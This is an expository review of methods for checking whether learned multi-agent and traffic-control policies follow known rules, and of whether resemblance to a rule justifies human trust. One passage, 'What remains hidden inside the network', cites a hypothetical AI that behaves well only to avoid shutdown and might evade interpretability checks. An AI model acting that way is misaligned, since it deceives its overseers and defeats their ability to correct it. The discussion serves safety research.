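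The researchers also calculated mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity helps predict another. An agent's observations helped little in predicting its actions in the original teams, but much more in the teams with cyclic partners. The low figure alone would be weak evidence that agents ignore their observations. If every agent always repeated one action, the observations would never vary, and the mutual information would be zero even for an agent that would have reacted to a change. Replacing the partners with cyclic ones makes the observations vary, so the researchers could test whether the agent reacts.

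A rule that holds under all these changes may still fail under one that nobody tried. Shah and colleagues consider this a central difficulty, because many features of the world stay fixed during training and it is hard to foresee which will matter. For the agent that followed the anti-expert, the Cultural General Intelligence Team suggested training with a wider range of partners. This would also help explain the agent, because the two rules would then predict different behaviour in ordinary training runs.

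### Running the rule in place of the policy

A replacement test puts the rule in control of the agents and checks whether the outcomes stay the same. It can expose errors that hardly affect the agreement rate, because a single wrong move may lead to states from which the rule never recovers. For example, when Kazhdan and colleagues' extracted rules replaced the football takers' learned policies, episodes became about 12 per cent longer.

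In a team, the researcher must decide how many agents to replace with the rule. Replacing all of them shows how well the rule works with copies of itself, while replacing only one shows whether it works with the remaining agents' learned policies. In the earlier example of the robots with swapped roles, the rule would pass if it controlled both robots but fail if it controlled only one.

#### A script for four tanks

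In *MEASE*, Wai, Geng and colleagues (2026) took an explanation of how a learned team of four tanks behaves in a StarCraft battle and ran it as a strategy. To produce the explanation, they recorded 1,000 games, grouped similar games and divided a typical game into short intervals. For each interval, they kept only the actions that at least two tanks took. The result is a short script in which the tanks move west away from the enemy, spread out to the north and south, move west again, advance east, and then concentrate their fire on enemies 1, 4, 2 and 3 in turn.

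| Controller | Win rate |
|---|---:|
| Learned team | 93.7% |
| Extracted script | 93.2% |
| Script with one of the spreading moves changed from south to west | 88.1% |
| Script with some tanks sent north at step 8 | 69.9% |
| Script without spreading | 19.8% |

The script's win rate was 93 per cent, which is more than 99 per cent of the learned team's win rate. The paper's summary mistakenly gives 93 per cent as the script's performance relative to the learned team's.

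The altered scripts show that not every sensible plan would win the battle. Spreading out before the fight is evidently essential to this script.

However, the script fixes the move for each step in advance, regardless of what happens in the battle, whereas the learned tanks receive new observations at every step. The two can win equally often because Wai and colleagues' scenario has little randomness, so much the same battle takes place each time. Tessera and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents given only the time step could win many maps of an older StarCraft benchmark. The replacement test therefore shows that tanks can win these battles without responding to the enemy's movements, but not whether the learned tanks respond to them anyway. Starting the enemy tanks in different places would help to answer this, since the script would still make the same moves at the same times.

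#### A rule for a swimmer

Comparing several outcomes makes the test more demanding. In *Learning to traverse convective flows at moderate to high Rayleigh numbers*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single simulated swimmer to travel a set horizontal distance with limited thrust, through a fluid that circulates because it is hot at the bottom and cold at the top. The Rayleigh number measures how strongly the heat drives the flow, and a higher number means more turbulence.

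To find out what the learned swimmers did, Xu and colleagues compared them with particles that simply drift. At a Rayleigh number of 10⁸, 64.5 per cent of the swimmers were in regions where the fluid stretches more than it rotates, compared with 15.6 per cent of the drifting particles. The swimmers were avoiding the centres of vortices, where particles get trapped. From this and other observations, the researchers wrote a rule that switches off the horizontal thrust when three conditions hold:

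- The swimmer is outside any strongly rotating region.
- The vertical flow is weak compared with the total flow.
- The current runs against the direction of travel.

In all other situations, the swimmer pushes forwards as hard as it can. The rule has two thresholds, one for rotation and one for vertical flow. Xu and colleagues set them using Rayleigh numbers of 10⁷ and 10⁸ and kept them unchanged up to 10¹¹, so the test also included conditions that weren't used to set the thresholds.

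The rule kept a high success rate in the more turbulent flows, but it didn't reproduce the learned policy's other results. The learned policy used less energy from 10⁹ upwards. At 10⁸ the rule sometimes used less, but it took longer because it could switch off its thrust and get stuck for a while in a large vortex. Comparing only success rates would have missed both differences. Xu and colleagues present the rule mainly as an aid to interpretation, which seems right. It captures the policy of saving thrust when pushing would be wasteful, but the network evidently has a better way of deciding when that is.

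#### Why equal outcomes are not enough

Even if the rule matched the policy on every outcome, that would not prove that they make decisions in the same way. In the row of twelve cells, Nearest and Split earn the same score when robot A starts in cell 1, so replacing one with the other would not change the result. The test needs layouts in which the candidate rules earn different scores, such as the one with A in cell 5, just as a comparison of actions needs diagnostic states.

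Some rules choose different actions but score the same as each other in every layout. For example, if two parcels are equally far from both robots, the score is the same whichever robot takes which. A replacement test can't detect such differences, so it works best together with a comparison of actions. Conversely, Xie and colleagues' traffic rules matched most of a controller's decisions but caused longer journeys. A rule that fails a replacement test is a poor substitute for the policy, but it may still describe most of the policy's decisions correctly.

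### Editing one preference

Replacing a policy tests the whole rule at once. To find out which part produces an outcome, a researcher can change one part and leave the rest as it is. Zhang and Zhao did this with their simulated ring, where cooperators produce a resource and learn where to move.

They first summarized the cooperators' private tables in a single rule. It pools the decisions of all the cooperators and sorts them by how rich the agent's own patch is and whether exactly one neighbouring patch is richer. If one is, the rule picks an action at random with these probabilities, which come from populations in which only the cooperators learned:

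| Own patch | Towards the richer patch | Stay | Away from it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poor | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Intermediate | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Rich | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.19 |

In other situations, the agent stays as often as the cooperators did and otherwise moves left or right with equal probability. The rule ignores crowding and differences between agents.

Zhang and Zhao then ran this rule and two edited versions from new starting positions, with five runs for each of ten trained populations. One edit made moves towards and away from the richer patch equally likely without changing the probability of staying, so on a poor patch each kind of move had a probability of about 0.40. The other edit set the probability of staying to one third everywhere but kept the relative probabilities of the two directions.

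| What the cooperators follow | Clustering index |
|---|---:|
| Their learned tables | 24.6 |
| Pooled rule | 27.3 |
| Pooled rule without the preference for richer patches | 1.0 |
| Pooled rule with staying set to one third | 28.0 |

Without the preference for richer patches, the index was between 0.8 and 1.2 in all 50 runs, as it would be for agents scattered at random, and welfare returned to about the level of random movement. The second edit removed the tendency to stop on reaching a rich patch, and the pooled rule still clustered just as strongly. That tendency therefore doesn't explain the pooled rule's clusters, although the probabilities alone might have suggested that it did.

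These conclusions apply to the pooled rule. Zhang and Zhao stress that this rule is a smaller model that reproduces the collective behaviour and isn't equivalent to the tables. For instance, the tables also respond to crowding, and they might produce some clustering through a mechanism that the pooled rule lacks.

#### The strength of a preference

The direction of a preference doesn't determine how strong its effects will be. In the three hand-designed rules from Zhang and Zhao's welfare comparison, the probability of each action is proportional to

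exp(λz).

Here z is 1 for a move to a richer patch, 0 for staying or moving to a similar patch, and −1 for a move to a poorer one. The clustering index was 39.9 with λ = 1 and 51.3 with λ = 3. Adding a penalty for crowding to the λ = 3 version lowered the index to 47.5. All three values are far above the learned policies' 24.6, although "move towards the richer patch" describes the learned policies as well as the hand-written ones.

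A possible reason is how the learned cooperators behave on rich patches. About half of their decisions occur on a rich patch with exactly one richer neighbour, and there they move towards that neighbour only about twice as often as away from it. Under the weakest hand-designed rule, the ratio is 2.7 if the other neighbour is similar and 7.4 if it is poorer. Zhang and Zhao fixed the three settings in advance and did not fit them to the learned policies, so a hand-written rule with better-chosen values might match them much more closely.

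#### Bands that travel round the ring

When cooperators learned four times as fast as defectors, their clusters formed bands that travelled steadily round the ring. Nothing in the environment distinguishes left from right, but in these populations most agents had come to favour the same direction. Across 172 trained populations, the cooperators' average preference correlated with the pattern's velocity at 0.984. As Zhang and Zhao note, this doesn't show that the preference causes the travel, since both figures come from the same runs.

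The pooled rule can't settle the question because it treats left and right as mirror images. It produced clusters but never a travelling band, so it would pass a replacement test based on clustering but fail one based on movement. Zhang and Zhao therefore extracted a more detailed rule that keeps left and right separate. Of the 50 populations whose learned policies produced travelling bands, 49 still travelled under this rule. They then averaged the rule with its mirror image, which removes any overall preference for one direction. None of the 50 travelled under the averaged rule, although clustering fell only slightly, from 16.3 under the learned policies to 15.6.

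They also made the same edit to the original tables, so the test doesn't rely on a simplified rule. At each decision, an agent has a 50 per cent chance of using its table normally. Otherwise, it looks up the mirror image of what it sees and takes the mirror image of the action it finds. Each agent keeps its own table and all its usual information.

#### The matched-noise control

This edit changes about a third of all decisions and also makes behaviour more random, which alone might break up a band. As a control, Zhang and Zhao kept the original tables but replaced enough decisions with random ones to change about as many actions as the edit did. A random choice among three actions differs from the original two thirds of the time, so changing a third of the actions requires choosing at random in about half of all decisions.

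The table shows results for two pairs of learning rates, with the cooperators' rate listed first. A separate test used weaker noise, which changed only 19 per cent of decisions.

| Policy | Travelling runs (0.2, 0.05) | Clustering (0.2, 0.05) | Travelling runs (0.05, 0.0125) | Clustering (0.05, 0.0125) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original tables | 49 of 50 | 14.8 | 50 of 50 | 22.6 |
| Mirror-image edit | 0 of 50 | 7.3 | 2 of 50 | 20.9 |
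| Matched noise | 4 of 50 | 3.0 | 4 of 50 | 2.5 |
| Weaker noise | 40 of 50 | 5.7 | 44 of 50 | 7.2 |

Matched noise also stopped nearly all the bands, so the loss of travel under the edit is weak evidence by itself. Their effects on clustering differ more. Noise weakens the clusters well before it stops them from travelling, whereas the edit stops the travel and leaves much stronger clusters. This difference is clearest at the lower learning rates, where the edit hardly reduced clustering. At the higher rates the edit halved clustering, so it was less selective there.

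The control matches how many actions change, but not the situations in which they change. A better control, if someone could devise one, would alter the same decisions without affecting the preference for one direction. Zhang and Zhao conclude that their results support a specific role for the directional preference but don't rule out every explanation based on randomness.

Editing one population at a time shows whose preference matters. With only the defectors edited, the band still travelled in all 100 runs. With only the cooperators edited, it travelled in 38 of 50 runs at the higher learning rates, more slowly than before, and in 6 of 50 at the lower rates. The band's movement therefore depends mainly on the cooperators' preference, but at the higher learning rates the defectors' preference can often sustain a slower band.

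### Swapping the training partners

An agent's partners shape what it learns in training and change the situations it meets afterwards. Zhang and Zhao separated these effects by combining populations from different training runs. They tested two groups of cooperators with the same randomly moving defectors. Cooperators that had trained with random defectors had more than twice the clustering index of those that had trained with learning defectors. Since both groups had the same partners in the test, the difference must come from what the cooperators had learned.

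Both populations "move towards the richer patch", but the pooled rules suggest that cooperators trained with learning defectors do so much less consistently. On a poor patch, they moved towards a richer neighbour with a probability of 0.44 and away from it with a probability of 0.24, compared with 0.71 and 0.08 for the others. The two populations also respond in opposite ways to trained defectors, as described at the start. In the population that clustered more, total welfare fell from 1,759 to 883.

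Further training can also change what explains the behaviour. As training continued at the higher pair of learning rates, the shared preference for a direction repeatedly weakened and reversed, and the bands appeared and disappeared. Editing a policy frozen at one point in training doesn't show what a later version relies on.

### An edit for the parcel robots

The mirror-image edit requires only the policy's action in a reflected situation, so it would also work on a network, not just on tables that can be read directly, like those of Zhang and Zhao's agents. For preferences that don't correspond to a symmetry, the researcher has to override the network's output or alter its input instead.

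For the parcel robots, the preference to edit is the apparent habit of taking any adjacent parcel. Whenever a robot is next to a parcel that Split would leave to its partner, the researcher replaces the network's move with Split's. The network controls every other move. If the proposed rule is right, the effects on two of the earlier layouts should be:

| Robot A | Robot B | Parcels | Steps before the edit | Steps after the edit | Change in score |
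|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cell 5 | Cell 8 | Cells 7 and 12 | 6 | 4 | +0.2 |
| Cell 1 | Cell 8 | Cells 7 and 10 | 4 | 5 | −0.1 |

This test is demanding because the prediction is a gain in one layout and a loss in the other. Random interference could easily lower both scores, but it is unlikely to save two steps in the first layout. If the test fails because robot B turns back towards cell 7 as soon as the network regains control, the robots don't follow Split in the remaining states, and the second half of the proposed rule is wrong.

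### What remains hidden inside the network

All these experiments measure only actions and their results, so they can't distinguish networks that act alike but work differently. For example, one parcel network might compare distances, while another might have memorized which moves worked in thousands of layouts.

Shah and colleagues give a more troubling example of two hypothetical systems that act identically in training. One does a task as its designers intended. The other has a different goal but behaves well because it knows that people would otherwise shut it down. New conditions would distinguish them only if the second system then behaved differently. Shah and colleagues suggest examining a network's computations to check that it produces good outputs for good reasons. They warn, however, that a deceptive system might learn to evade this check too.

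The Cultural General Intelligence Team used a simple classifier to find individual neurons in its sphere-visiting agent that indicate whether the expert is present, and tested their importance by intervening on them. Another neuron becomes active whenever the agent is inside a sphere, regardless of the reward. This is consistent with an agent that follows its partner without checking whether the route is correct, but other neurons might carry the information about reward. The evidence for this neuron is also only correlational, and testing whether it affects behaviour would require changing its activity and observing where the agent goes next.

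## Whether resemblance to a known rule justifies trust

People who supervise a learned controller seldom know how its network works. They may know only that it behaves much like a rule they understand. That resemblance could make them more willing to accept the controller, but it isn't always a good reason to, because a familiar-looking controller can still fail badly. Most of the evidence on acceptance comes from air traffic control, where researchers have tested whether people prefer advice that matches their own way of working.

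### Advice that copies the person it advises

*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015) defines strategic conformance as how closely an automated system's problem-solving style matches the individual person's. Style includes both the solution and the reasoning behind it, but the experiments matched only the solutions. Agreement rates have the same limitation, because they compare what two policies do and not how they decide.

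In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 16 air traffic controllers received advice on how to keep aircraft apart. Some of the advice was disguised replays of their own past solutions, which they believed came from a machine. They accepted these replays more often than other advice and responded to them faster, but still rejected 25 per cent of them.

To look for the reason, the 2015 study had 14 Swedish participants solve the same conflict between two aircraft four times, with other scenarios in between so that they wouldn't recognize it. Two weeks later they were given it again, with advice that followed either their own usual solution or a colleague's different but acceptable one. The nine trainees accepted 14 of 18 pieces of advice in their own style (77.8 per cent) and 12 of 18 in a colleague's (66.7 per cent), a difference that was not statistically significant. The five experienced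 participants accepted 19 of 20 pieces of advice across both kinds. Some said in a questionnaire that they had accepted advice they disagreed with, so a high acceptance rate can reflect compliance as well as trust.

The earlier rejections may have occurred because people don't always solve a conflict in the same way, or because the researchers matched the wrong aspect of the solution. Aircraft A can pass behind aircraft B because somebody turned A or because somebody turned B. These count as the same solution if we classify them by which aircraft passes behind, but not if we classify them by which aircraft turned. Westin, Borst and Hilburn found four such ways of classifying solutions, and some participants were consistent under one and inconsistent under another. A researcher faces the same problem when deciding whether two robots that take different routes to one parcel are following the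 same rule.

The experienced participants were more likely to say that advice resembled their own solutions when they thought it came from a person, even though the advice was the same. There were few participants, so this is only tentative evidence.

### Personal, group and optimised advice

The European project MAHALO tested conformance on a larger scale, in Italy and Sweden. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, give the number of air traffic controllers as 35. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, count 34 and analyse results from 32. Advice came from three kinds of model:

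- **Personal:** The researchers built these models by hand from each participant's six earlier solutions to a conflict, because there was too little data to train a network for each person.
- **Group:** A neural network learned from the participants' pooled solutions.
- **Optimised:** A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the settings of a hand-written rule that steers aircraft as if they repelled each other and their destinations attracted them. It used no data on the participants' preferences.

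There were also three levels of explanation. The first showed the proposed heading as a line, the second added a diagram of the headings that would cause a conflict, and the third added text that included the intended distance between the aircraft. Every participant saw all nine combinations in each of two conflicts.

| Country | Conflict | Advice with higher agreement ratings | Advice with lower ratings |
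|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | A | Optimised | Personal and group |
| Italy | B | No overall difference | – |
| Sweden | A | Personal and optimised | Group |
| Sweden | B | Personal and group | Optimised |

Personal advice did well in Sweden, but in the first Italian conflict people preferred the optimised advice. They changed its planned separation by an average of 0.54 nautical miles, compared with 1.62 for personal advice. When given the least explanation, they rated the optimised advice as closer to what they would have done than the advice modelled on their own solutions. *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the European Commission's CORDIS summary of the project, reports that personalisation had an effect, but not always in the same direction.

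The personal models were the weakest part of the experiment because most participants varied their solutions across the six attempts. The optimised advice also differed between countries. In Italy it came early and aimed for a separation of about 7 nautical miles, while in Sweden it came late and aimed for more than 10.

Separation mattered a great deal. Westin and colleagues divided the participants by how close their usual separation was to that of the optimised advice. In the second Italian conflict, with the fullest explanation, the closer half typically left the separation unchanged, while the other half changed it by a median of 2.57 nautical miles. The pattern was similar in most other comparisons, but each half contained only seven or nine people. If the pattern holds up, an adviser may need to match people only on the quantity they care about most. Westin and colleagues suggest letting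 users set their preferred separation while the system optimises the rest.

Explanation had no significant overall effect. In some cases, more explanation was associated with lower agreement, perhaps because it made an unwelcome separation easier to notice. Lower agreement is not necessarily a failure because, as CORDIS points out, a good explanation should make people less likely to accept poor advice.

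CORDIS also warns that personalised advice can influence the people it is meant to match. In the experiment, the advice was always to turn a single aircraft, although some participants preferred to turn both slightly. If such people gradually adopted the system's approach, a later test would find a close match that the system had partly caused.

### Agreement before and after advice

When a person and an adviser often agree, the person may have followed the advice or may have been going to make the same choice anyway. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) separated the two by asking 596 participants to answer before and after seeing advice. Participants judged whether defendants would reoffend, whether speed daters wanted to meet again, or whether people in photographs were over 21.

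The researchers constructed the advisers to be equally accurate but make different mistakes. One kind was wrong on the questions that most people get wrong, another on questions that most people get right, and a third on random questions.

| Adviser's mistakes | Agreement before advice | Agreement after advice | Opposing advice taken |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Similar to people's | 74% | 84% | 43% |
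| Random | 56% | 69% | 31% |
| Opposite to people's | 43% | 58% | 26% |

People ended up agreeing with the similar adviser much more often, but this doesn't show that it was more persuasive, because the gap was even wider before anyone saw the advice. The similar adviser raised agreement by 10 percentage points and the dissimilar one by 14, because the dissimilar one contradicted people more often. But when an adviser contradicted them, people were considerably more likely to give way to the similar one. They also thought the similar adviser was about 6 percentage points more accurate, although it wasn't.

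The similar adviser had more influence even when it was wrong. Using a statistical model, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues estimated that people took 47 per cent of correct opposing advice from the similar adviser and 36 per cent from the dissimilar one. For incorrect opposing advice, the figures were 34 and 12 per cent, so similarity increased people's use of bad advice more than their use of good advice. This may be partly because the dissimilar adviser made its mistakes on easy questions, where people were probably sure of their answers. People's final answers were slightly more accurate with the dissimilar adviser.

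These were isolated judgements by online volunteers, and the advisers weren't learned policies. The result is still a warning for anyone who wants to use resemblance to win acceptance, because resemblance can also make errors more persuasive.

### Working with a familiar partner

Unlike an adviser, a teammate acts at the same time as the person. In the cattle-herding experiment by bin Kamruddin and colleagues, 62 people each played with one of three software partners, without knowing which. The first followed the rule derived from human play. The second was a network trained with copies of itself, and the third was a network trained alongside the rule, which stood in for a human. All three used the same movement model and differed only in how they chose which animal to herd.

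The researchers compared each partner's choices and paths with recordings of people who had played together. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rule's paths scored 0.07 higher than those of the network trained alongside the rule and 0.12 higher than those of the network trained with its own copies. This order isn't surprising, since the rule came from watching people do this kind of task. The results show that training beside a human-like rule can bring a network closer to human behaviour, though not as close as the rule itself.

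The partner had little effect on how typical people's own play was. Their paths didn't differ significantly between the three groups. Their choices of animal differed only with five animals, and only between people paired with the rule and people paired with the network trained alongside the rule. People paired with the least human-like partner didn't differ significantly from either group. The experiment didn't measure trust, so people may have found some partners easier to work with even though they adapted to all three.

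### Learning when to take over

Trust is well placed if people rely on a good policy more than on a bad one. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) tested this directly in an early user study. It asked people to compare a policy's behaviour with their own understanding of the task, rather than with a named rule.

A critical state is one in which the choice of action matters a great deal. The researchers identified such states from the policy's own value estimates, as those in which

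max Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a) > t,

where both terms range over the available actions and t is a threshold. They trained two networks to steer a simulated car past slower traffic. The better one crashed once every 700 steps and the worse one once every 640, but the worse one also failed in some simple situations that the better one handled.

Sixty people saw either ten critical states from each policy, randomly chosen states or a one-minute drive. They then rated their trust in the policies and said whether they would take control in various situations. Those who had seen critical states tended to say they trusted the better policy more, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. However, they were significantly more willing to take control from the worse policy. The other two groups showed no such difference.

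Viewing critical states helped people tell the two policies apart, but it also made them less inclined to take over from either one. The study used only two policies, so it can't show how often the method would identify the better one.

In a preliminary study with the video game Pong, people reacted strongly when they saw a policy make the wrong move in a critical state, but their stated trust did not fall significantly when the examples left out an important kind of state. A demonstration of how closely a controller follows a rule has the same weakness, because viewers can judge the situations they see but may not notice that the most dangerous ones are missing.

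Huang and colleagues leave open what to do about a policy that performs well but treats the wrong states as critical. They suspect that it would fail in unfamiliar conditions and shouldn't be trusted. But its unusual choices may also be why it performs well, so it needs to be tested in new conditions before anyone can judge whether to trust it.

### Why a proven guarantee doesn't carry over

A rule's mathematical guarantee does not automatically extend to a learned policy that behaves similarly. For example, MaxPressure, which gives green to the phase with the greatest pressure, has a guarantee called maximum stability. If demand is low enough that some way of running the signals could serve every movement with a little capacity to spare, MaxPressure will keep the long-run average queue below a finite limit. It does not require demand to be known in advance.

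*A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* sets out the proof, which has four main steps:

1. Measure congestion by adding up the squares of all the queue lengths. Squaring makes long queues count for more.
2. Show that MaxPressure always chooses the signals that minimize an upper bound on the expected increase in this total.
3. Show that the expected change at each step is therefore at most k − ε|X|, where |X| is the overall size of the queues, and k and ε are positive constants. When queues are long enough, this is negative, so congestion tends to fall.
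4. Add up the changes over a long period. Because the total of the squares can't go below zero, the average size of the queues can't exceed k/ε in the long run.

The second step relies on what MaxPressure does in every possible state, but an agreement rate describes only the states in a log. States with very long queues matter most in the proof and are the rarest in the log.

In a hypothetical junction, two roads meet and every car leaves the area after crossing. At each step, one road gets a green light and one car from it can cross. An average of 0.45 cars arrive on each road per step, or 0.9 in total, so the junction can handle the traffic. MaxPressure here gives the green light to the road with the longer queue. A learned policy does the same until the queue on road 2 exceeds 40 cars, which never happened in training, and then gives every green light to road 1.

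In a log of normal traffic, this policy agrees with MaxPressure 100 per cent of the time. Then an accident leaves 50 cars waiting on road 2. MaxPressure would clear the backlog, because up to one car can leave per step and only 0.9 arrive. Under the learned policy, the queue on road 2 keeps growing indefinitely, by an average of 0.45 cars per step.

The proof does allow some differences. If the pressure of the policy's chosen phase were always within a fixed amount of the highest pressure, k would be larger but the average queue would still have a limit. The example has no such fixed amount, because the difference in pressure grows with the queue on road 2. The review describes a related result for a version of MaxPressure that reduces the scores of movements into a congested district. This version provably keeps the guarantee as long as the reduction has a limit.

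Even small changes to the written rule require a new proof. For example, another version forces a pedestrian crossing to open after a maximum wait. It remains stable, but possibly over a smaller range of traffic demand, because the crossing takes time away from cars. A neural network that resembles the rule should face at least the same requirement, because nobody has written down how it differs from the rule.

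According to the review, the same caution applies to learning. Some systems that use learning only to adjust parts of MaxPressure have their own proofs. But when a neural network chooses the signals itself, MaxPressure's guarantee doesn't automatically apply, even if its training relied heavily on pressure.

The guarantee also depends on a simplified model of traffic. In the original version, queues take up no space, cars join the next queue immediately and the proportions turning each way stay fixed. Real roads fill up and block the junctions behind them. Even if the guarantee carried over to a learned policy, it would still depend on these conditions.

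For the single junction, a more reliable way to obtain stability is to let MaxPressure take over whenever either queue exceeds 40 cars. The learned policy would then control only a finite number of situations, and congestion would tend to fall whenever the queues grew long. The guarantee would come from the takeover, so it would hold even if the learned policy looked nothing like MaxPressure.

### The case for familiar behaviour

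Familiarity is still useful, because a supervisor who knows roughly what a controller will do next can plan around it and notice when something is wrong. In the advice experiment, people rated the similar adviser about 0.6 points more predictable than the dissimilar one on a five-point scale, although the experiment didn't test whether people could actually predict it better.

In air traffic control, familiar solutions are also easier to communicate. According to *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers expect tidy headings and standard flows of traffic. Mathematical optimisation often produces routes that keep aircraft apart but look erratic, which reduces trust and makes them harder to express in standard radio phrases. A slightly shorter route may not justify a more complicated instruction to the pilot.

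Westin, Borst and Hilburn note that air traffic controllers regularly hand over to colleagues, who have to understand what is going on. A system that adapted to the first controller's style could make the handover harder. This is a reason to match shared practice more than individual habits. A published rule avoids the problem because everyone can learn it.

### What a matching requirement would cost

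If a learned policy must match a rule everywhere, it can't do better than the rule. If it only has to match in, say, 95 per cent of cases, it could improve on the rule in the rest, but it could also make a few disastrous mistakes.

Rewarding a policy for resembling a known rule can remove useful departures from that rule. In the earlier parcel-robot layout where robot B saves a step by first taking the parcel next to it, the team gains 0.1 points from a single move that differs from Split. A training penalty of more than 0.1 points per departure would teach B to give up the better plan.

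A learned policy that matches a known rule can also copy the rule's flaws. Suppose one phase at a junction serves 15 waiting cars, but the road ahead is full with 10 cars. Another phase serves 4 cars with a clear road ahead. If cars cross at the same rate in both phases, MaxPressure scores them 5 and 4 and gives green to the first, although none of its cars can move. A learned controller would be right to choose the second phase, but that choice would lower its agreement rate with MaxPressure. Some newer versions of MaxPressure correct this flaw by giving movements into a full road a score of zero or less, so the agreement rate would depend on which version the engineer used.

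Westin, Borst and Hilburn concede that strategic conformance has a similar problem, since it doesn't measure the quality of decisions and will sometimes just reproduce human errors. They think it is mainly useful early on, when people won't use a system because they don't trust it, and so don't get the experience they need to trust it. They propose starting with advice close to a person's own style and gradually moving towards better solutions as trust grows.

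That could help people get used to a good system, but it would work equally well for a bad one. The later advice needs its own evidence of quality, because people's trust in it will be based on different, earlier advice. They should also know that the system is changing, or they may keep expecting the behaviour they first learned to predict.

### Agreement in approval and monitoring

Researchers in the traffic, scheduling and robotics studies described earlier used agreement with rules to describe, train or imitate policies, but none made it a condition for putting a controller into service. A related approach assesses an AI system by the standards for people who do the same job. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control with a Regulated Assessment Framework* (2026) cites the British regulator's training objectives for new air traffic controllers and international guidance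 on assessing their competence. A competence standard can allow several good solutions to the same conflict, not just the one a particular rule would produce.

If an operator used agreement with a known rule when deciding whether to approve a learned policy, it would make more sense as a way to choose cases for review than as a pass mark. Reviewers could examine the disagreements with the most serious estimated consequences and add tests for rare conditions such as blocked roads, failed sensors and unfamiliar partners. They would need an explanation for any departure from the rule, but wouldn't count it as a fault in itself.

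After deployment, alerting a supervisor every time the policy departs from the rule could produce too many alerts to review. A signal controller that makes a decision every 5 seconds makes 720 an hour. If it agrees with the rule 95 per cent of the time, it departs from it 36 times an hour, and a person supervising ten such junctions would receive 360 alerts an hour. The system would have to log most departures and send an alert only when one looks harmful or the rate of departures changes.

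A rise in disagreement from 5 to 15 per cent would be worth investigating, but it wouldn't show whether the controller or the rule was coping better. The cause might be a change in traffic, a faulty sensor or a software update. Steady agreement can also hide a fault. If a broken detector reports that a crowded road is empty, the learned controller and the rule may both leave that road on red. Catching this requires a separate source of information, such as a camera or a record of how long cars have waited.
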